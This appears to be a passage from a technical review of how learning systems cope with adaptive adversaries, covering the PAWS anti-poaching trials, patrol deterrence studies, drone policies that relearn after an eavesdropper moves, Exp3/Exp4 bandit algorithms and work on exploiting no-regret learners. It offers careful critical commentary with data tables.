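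Poachers have strong reasons to avoid being caught, and researchers don't control what they do. In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) tested PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. PAWS uses past patrol records and landscape features such as terrain to predict where rangers will find signs of poaching, mostly snares. A separate program can then plan patrol routes. Neither the prediction system nor the route planner uses reinforcement learning.

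The researchers chose areas that rangers had seldom patrolled and divided them into high, medium and low predicted risk. They didn't tell the rangers which was which. The table shows how many of the one-kilometer squares that rangers visited had signs of poaching.

| Trial | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, November–December 2017 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 |
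| Murchison Falls, January–March 2018 | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 |
| Srepok, December 2018–January 2019 | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |
| Srepok, February–March 2019 | 7 of 22 | 2 of 25 | None |

The Cambodian results are more convincing than the Ugandan ones. Rangers in Uganda's Murchison Falls spent more effort in the high-risk squares even though they didn't know the risk categories, and more effort turns up more snares. In the first trial there, they walked about 4 kilometers per high-risk square and 1.3 per low-risk square. Per kilometer walked, they found poaching about twice as often in the low-risk squares, though that figure is based on only two finds. In the first trial in Cambodia's Srepok, the effort per square was similar in all three risk groups, and the high-risk squares still had far more poaching.

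These trials tested the predictions, not the patrol routes. Xu and colleagues also report that taking uncertainty into account when planning routes increases snare detection by an average of 30 percent. They calculated that figure by scoring the routes with the model, using the same formula that the planner had maximized for the improved routes. Rangers didn't walk the competing routes to compare how many snares they found on each.

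*AI for Social Impact* (2020), an overview of the project, describes earlier trials in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park and a test of the route planner in Malaysia. The Malaysian patrol found many signs of human and animal activity, but we can't tell from this how much a patrol on another route would have found.

The trials also give little evidence about whether the predictions stay accurate once poachers start to respond to them. Each trial lasted two or three months, in places where poachers had seen few rangers. Xu and colleagues train on only the latest three years or so of records, and note that older records are less useful for prediction. They give several possible reasons, including changes in the number of rangers and in the price of illegal wildlife products.

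Poachers who use different methods can also create new problems for the model. SMART, which makes patrol software used in hundreds of parks, describes a field test of PAWS in Belize, where poachers use firearms instead of snares and illegal logging is a major threat. The project's researchers expected these differences to bring "a whole new set of challenges".

### How poachers respond to patrols

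*Detecting deterrence from patrol data* explains that rangers catch few poachers and find few snares, so conservationists often assume that patrols work mainly by discouraging future poaching. If patrols do work this way, poachers are adaptive adversaries, and a patrol plan based on their past behavior will change how they behave.

In *Game Theory on the Ground*, Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2020) looked for this response in patrol records from Murchison Falls and Queen Elizabeth for 2010 to 2016. They had to separate the effect of past patrols on poachers from the effect of current patrols on detection, because rangers who search less also find less. Their logistic model resembles the one described earlier for simulated poachers but also includes current patrol effort.

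After accounting for current effort, the researchers estimated that heavier past patrols reduced poaching in every version of the analysis. In the monthly data from Queen Elizabeth, a one-standard-deviation increase in the previous month's patrols reduced the odds of finding poaching by about 15 percent. In the yearly data, the reduction was about 26 percent. The later MIRROR paper by Xu and colleagues reports that the Queen Elizabeth estimates were statistically significant.

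Poachers probably notice missing snares more than they notice rangers. Only 111 of the 89,491 patrol observations in Queen Elizabeth National Park were direct sightings of poachers. Replacing past patrol effort with past discoveries of poaching increased the estimated deterrent effect in six of the eight versions of the analysis.

The records also show the shift into neighboring squares that MIRROR's simulated poachers reproduce. But all this evidence is observational, because nobody assigned patrols at random. If a group of poachers gradually worked its way across a park and rangers followed the signs, heavy patrols in one square would precede poaching next door even if the poachers ignored the rangers. The model accounts for lasting differences in how attractive squares are to poachers, but it can't rule out a temporary movement like this. Some of the estimates for the two parks also agree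 almost to the third decimal place, which is odd because the parks differ in terrain and in how often rangers find poaching. The second park may therefore add less independent support than it seems to.

Other studies of deterrence have had mixed results. Xu and colleagues cite a study of four protected areas in which more patrolling deterred snaring in only one. *The evidence base for ranger patrol effectiveness in conservation*, a review, found tentative signs that wildlife is more abundant where rangers patrol, but it couldn't confirm that patrols were the cause because the studies commonly lacked a comparison. *Evaluating the efficacy of an integrated law enforcement approach* reports that rangers in Sumatra carried out 457 patrols between 2015 and 2019, adjusting their strategy as they went. They removed 780 snares and got better at finding them, but the share of the area with snares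 didn't change. The poachers may have ignored the patrols or replaced the snares they lost.

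## Experiments with policies that adapt during operation

The rangers in Sumatra adjusted their patrols as they went. A controller that keeps learning after deployment can do the same, so its designers don't have to specify the adversary's behavior in advance. But a mission may be too short for the controller to gain enough experience. A drone that flies for half an hour and decides once a second makes only 1,800 decisions, with no chance to start over.

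### Relearning after the eavesdropper moves

Alwarafy and colleagues kept training their policies while the eavesdropper, which follows a random waypoint model, moved every 1,000 episodes. Their network has ten drones that can each transmit, relay or jam. The table compares their preferred algorithm, PPO, with two other standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The last column covers one of the five periods between moves.

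| Algorithm | Episodes of initial training | Episodes to relearn after a move |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,506 | 357 |
| DDPG | 2,286 | 467 |
| A3C | 3,498 | 701 |

All three algorithms relearned in about a fifth to a quarter of their initial training time. PPO relearned fastest, but it had also been the fastest in initial training. Relearning sped up over the five periods, by a factor of about 1.9 for PPO and 1.7 for the others. The researchers attribute this speedup to experience gained in earlier periods, but they show only one sequence of positions, and the later positions may have been easier.

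Relearning over 357 episodes is very different from adapting within a flight. The drones' speed limit and maximum move per slot imply that a slot lasts 1.25 seconds. The paper doesn't give the number of slots per episode, but if it were only 20, relearning would take two and a half hours. The simulated eavesdropper stays in one place throughout, whereas a person walking at 1 meter per second could cross the area in less than four minutes. The simulator also resets the network before each episode. Real drones would have to continue from wherever their mistakes had left them, and they couldn't take back data the eavesdropper had intercepted.

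A real network might not have the feedback it needs to relearn. The reward includes the secrecy rate, which depends on how well the eavesdropper receives the signal, and a silent eavesdropper doesn't reveal that. The drones could estimate the secrecy rate if they knew where the eavesdropper was, but then the policy could use the position directly. In this study the policy's inputs include past secrecy rates but not the eavesdropper's position, which may be why it has to relearn every time the eavesdropper moves.

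Some policies need much less new data. One of the four-legged robot's pursuit policies improved with only five minutes of new data and help from its teacher. A policy can also adapt without changing its weights if its inputs include the history of the current encounter. *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024) proposes training such policies for games against varied opponents. Such a policy could respond within a single flight, but only in ways it had learned beforehand.

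### How Exp3 learns

A learner needs less experience when it has less to learn, as in a *multi-armed bandit* problem, where it repeatedly chooses among K options and sees only the reward of the one it chose. The Exp3 algorithm solves this problem without assuming that rewards follow any fixed pattern.

Suppose a drone is looking for a target in 25 cells and can search any one of them at each step. It scores 1 if it finds the target and 0 otherwise. Exp3 then works as follows:

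1. Give every cell a weight of 1.
2. Calculate the probability of searching each cell i, which is pᵢ = (1 − ε)·wᵢ/Σwⱼ + ε/K. Here wᵢ is the cell's weight, and ε is the share of searches set aside for exploration.
3. Pick a cell at random with these probabilities, search it and record the reward r.
4. Divide the reward by the probability of the choice, to get r/pᵢ.
5. Multiply the searched cell's weight by exp(ε·r/(K·pᵢ)), leave the other weights alone, and return to step 2.

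Dividing by the search probability in step 4 keeps cells from gaining weight merely because the drone searches them more often. At the start, the drone searches each cell with probability 0.04, so finding the target there counts as 1/0.04 = 25. If the target is in that cell, the average credit is 0.04 × 25 = 1, the same as if the drone were certain to search there.

With ε = 0.1, the first find raises a cell's weight by about 10.5 percent and its probability from 4 to 4.4 percent. Exploration keeps every cell's probability at or above 0.4 percent, so the drone never completely stops checking any cell.

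Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved that with a suitable ε, the expected regret after T steps is at most

2.63·√(T·K·ln K)

compared with the best fixed choice. For 25 cells, this comes to about 0.24 per step after 10,000 steps. After 100 steps the bound is 236 points, although the drone could have earned at most 100, so it guarantees nothing. It becomes informative only after about 560 steps, and after the 1,800 decisions of a half-hour flight it is still 0.56 per step.

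The best fixed choice is also a weak standard against a moving target. If the target spends equal time in all 25 cells, a drone that never leaves the best fixed cell has no regret, even though the target is there only 4 percent of the time. In the left-or-right game, a learner that only matches the best fixed side scores 0.5 against an eavesdropper that alternates, while the opposite-side rule scores the maximum of 1.

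### Searching for targets that change their habits

*An Online Learning Framework for UAV Target Search Missions in Non-Stationary Environments* (Khial, Mhaisen and colleagues, 2024) uses a contextual version of Exp3 because real drones can't jump between distant cells. Its simulated drone searches a grid of 36 cells and sees only the cell it occupies. Each cell has its own copy of Exp3, which chooses between staying put and moving to one of the eight neighboring cells. The targets move as a group around a leader that visits some cells more often than others.

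The drone eventually performed as well as the best policy for the leader's habits. At step 40,000 the leader switched to a different pattern, and the drone's performance dropped sharply before recovering. If the drone needed ten seconds to fly from one cell to the next, those first 40,000 steps would take more than four and a half days.

Using a separate copy for each cell slows learning, because a copy learns only while the drone is in its cell. The method also doesn't plan ahead, because it rewards a move only for what the drone finds in the next cell. If every target is more than one move away, all nine choices receive no reward, so the rewards don't guide the drone in the right direction.

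*An online learning framework for UAV search mission in adversarial environments* (Khial, Mhaisen and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways to recover faster. In one, a human operator notices that the targets have changed their habits and resets the learner. The other uses Exp4, an algorithm that combines recommendations from a group of "experts". Each expert recommends a probability for every move, and Exp4 gives more weight to the experts whose recommendations earn more reward.

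One expert was a copy of the contextual learner with its usual settings, and the other explored more. The table gives each learner's reward before and after the change, as a percentage of what the best policy would have earned.

| Learner | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 91 | 60 |
| More exploration | 61 | 96 |
| Exp4, combining both | 90 | 96 |
| Reset by an operator | 89 | 97 |

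Exp4 did nearly as well as the better expert in each phase, without anyone telling it that the targets had changed. But each phase lasted tens of thousands of steps, so the experiment doesn't show that Exp4 could adapt during an ordinary flight.

The researchers also compared contextual Exp3 with three reinforcement learning algorithms while the targets' habits stayed the same. At the best learning rate tested, Exp3 averaged a regret of 0.08 per step, compared with 0.17 for the best of the others. At the two other learning rates, the gap was only about 0.02. The comparison also favors Exp3, because the researchers limited the other algorithms to one-step episodes, so they could not learn to plan a route.

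Both papers warn that targets may watch the drone and try to deceive it, but the targets in their simulations move at random and do not react to the drone.

### Choosing among trained policies

The options in a bandit problem can also be complete policies. A designer can train several before the mission and use a bandit algorithm to find the one that works best. Two studies have tried this, but in both the attacker corrupted what the controlled robot or drone observed, and neither study tested an adversary whose movement was unknown.

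Liu and colleagues first build a short list of policies. They call a policy *dominated*, and therefore unnecessary, if some random mixture of the others does at least as well against every attacker. In each round of training, they look for a new policy and an attacker against which it clearly outscores every policy on the list. During operation, Exp3 picks one policy at the start of each episode, uses it until the end, and then updates that policy's weight based on the total reward.

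For an episode of H steps, each worth between 0 and 1, the average regret per episode after T episodes is at most

2H·√(K·ln K / T)

compared with the best of the K policies on the list. With five policies, the bound becomes informative after about 33 episodes, and after 800 it has fallen to 20 percent of the highest possible score. In tests on simulated robots, the algorithm identified the best of five policies within 800 episodes. If every episode were a half-hour flight, that would mean up to 400 hours in the air.

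With the list of policies, a two-legged walker scored 6,319 without an attack and 5,803 under the strongest attack. The best scores among three earlier methods were 4,178 and 2,722, respectively. As few as three policies were enough to improve on the earlier methods. The approach also did better than a single fixed policy against attackers that switched on and off.

The bound doesn't cover attackers that no policy on the list can handle. Liu and colleagues prove that even in a task with two states and two actions, a near-optimal list may need 2ᴴ policies, where H is the number of steps in an episode. For 20 steps, that is more than a million policies.

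In *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, Panda and Guo (2025) use a method that can switch policies during a flight. Their simulated drone must avoid moving obstacles while an attacker falsifies its readings. The drone has one ordinary policy and four trained with an adversary controlling 10 to 40 percent of each action.

*Thompson sampling* chooses among them by counting each policy's successes and failures. At each step, it draws a plausible success rate for each policy from a probability distribution based on those counts, and uses the policy with the highest draw. Draws vary widely for policies with little evidence, so those policies still get tried. The *discounted* version multiplies the old counts by 0.8 at every step. A result from ten steps ago has about 11 percent of its original weight, so the method can respond quickly when the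 attack changes.

Under attack, the switching drone earned about 50 percent more reward than the fixed policies. It also had about 5 percent more conflict-free flights than a drone with adversarial training. Undiscounted sampling and two other selection rules earned similar rewards, but discounted sampling was safer under strong attacks.

It is less clear that the drone could learn to switch during a mission. The researchers trained the sampler for 800 steps before first raising the attack strength, but an episode lasts at most 500 steps. The probability of "success" also depended on how little the attack changed a policy's estimates of future reward, not on whether the drone avoided an obstacle. Measuring that change requires estimates from uncorrupted readings, which a drone under attack wouldn't have. The obstacle in training also followed a predefined path, so the study relies on the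 same assumption about movement that switching might help to overcome.

Both methods could in principle handle unknown movement, because a bandit algorithm needs only a score for each choice. For example, a drone could carry the two policies that Wang and Gursoy tested against all four jammers. Against jammer 2, their success rates differ by 12.9 percentage points. Detecting that difference by the usual statistical standards would take roughly 90 flights with each policy.

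A program that recognizes the adversary can choose a specialist much sooner than a bandit algorithm can, but it can also be wrong. The winning CAGE entry chose the wrong specialist when a familiar intruder slowed down. A bandit algorithm would eventually correct such a mistake because it selects specialists based on their results.

### Misleading a learner

An adversary that knows the defender is learning can behave one way for a while and then switch. Suppose the left-or-right eavesdropper goes left for 1,000 steps and then right for 1,000. A jammer that covers whichever side has worked better so far succeeds almost every time in the first half and almost never in the second. Its average success rate is about 0.5, the same as choosing sides by coin toss, so the eavesdropper gains nothing overall, but it benefits if the ship sends its most sensitive messages in the second half.

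Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, work out when an opponent can profit from this kind of learner. They study *mean-based* algorithms, which nearly always choose an option with one of the best records so far. Common versions of Exp3 are mean-based. They compare the opponent's winnings with what it could get as the leader in a Stackelberg game.

If the two sides' scores always add up to the same number, the opponent can't do better than this in the long run. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) notes that in some other games where the learner has at least three options, the opponent can exceed this by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. An eavesdropper that also wants to avoid capture could be playing such a game.

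Deng and colleagues prove that a learner meeting a stricter standard, low *swap regret*, prevents these extra winnings. Such a learner couldn't have done much better by replacing one option with another every time it chose the first. The guarantee still concerns long-run averages, so it offers little protection on a short mission.

We know of no experiment in which an adversary deliberately misled a drone's learning algorithm and then changed its behavior. The closest measurement is the search drone's fall from 91 to 60 percent with the usual settings. The targets in that experiment changed their habits at a scheduled time, and a deceptive adversary could choose a more damaging moment. Faster forgetting helps a learner recover from such a change, but it also makes deception easier, because an adversary has to keep up the pretense only briefly if old results fade within about ten steps.

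The adversary may also learn from the defender. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) points out that each trial of a strategy shows the opponent how that strategy works, so past wins can overstate its chance of winning again. A bandit algorithm that relies on those wins may settle on a strategy just as the adversary learns to counter it.

Adapting to one opponent can also expose the learner to another. Shen and How (2022), in *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, tested this with simulated robots whose body parts belong to two competing agents, one trying to move forward and the other backward. The first agent adapted to a fixed opponent while a second opponent trained to exploit the changes. To limit the risk, they trained the agent against a model of its opponent that stayed close to a varied set of earlier opponents. They report that the agent adapted successfully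 and remained hard to exploit.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, used a small poker game to measure how much a program risks losing when it adapts to its opponent. Their program starts with an equilibrium strategy and departs from it only when the opponent's record shows a clear weakness. Before using a new strategy, the program calculates the most any opponent could win against that strategy, and rejects it if the extra loss could exceed 0.15 chips per hand. A simpler program used the same model of the opponent without this check, and its strategies could lose 2.04 chips per hand.

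Adapting still helped when the program was cautious. Against one opponent, a compromise strategy kept 46 percent of the possible gain with only 6 percent of the exposure. The program also worked within matches of 800 hands, where it could first change strategy after 40 hands. But it can check every possible response only because the game is small. A drone faces far too many possible flight paths to check them all, so its designers would have to search for damaging opponents instead. The Go experiments show that such searches can miss serious weaknesses.
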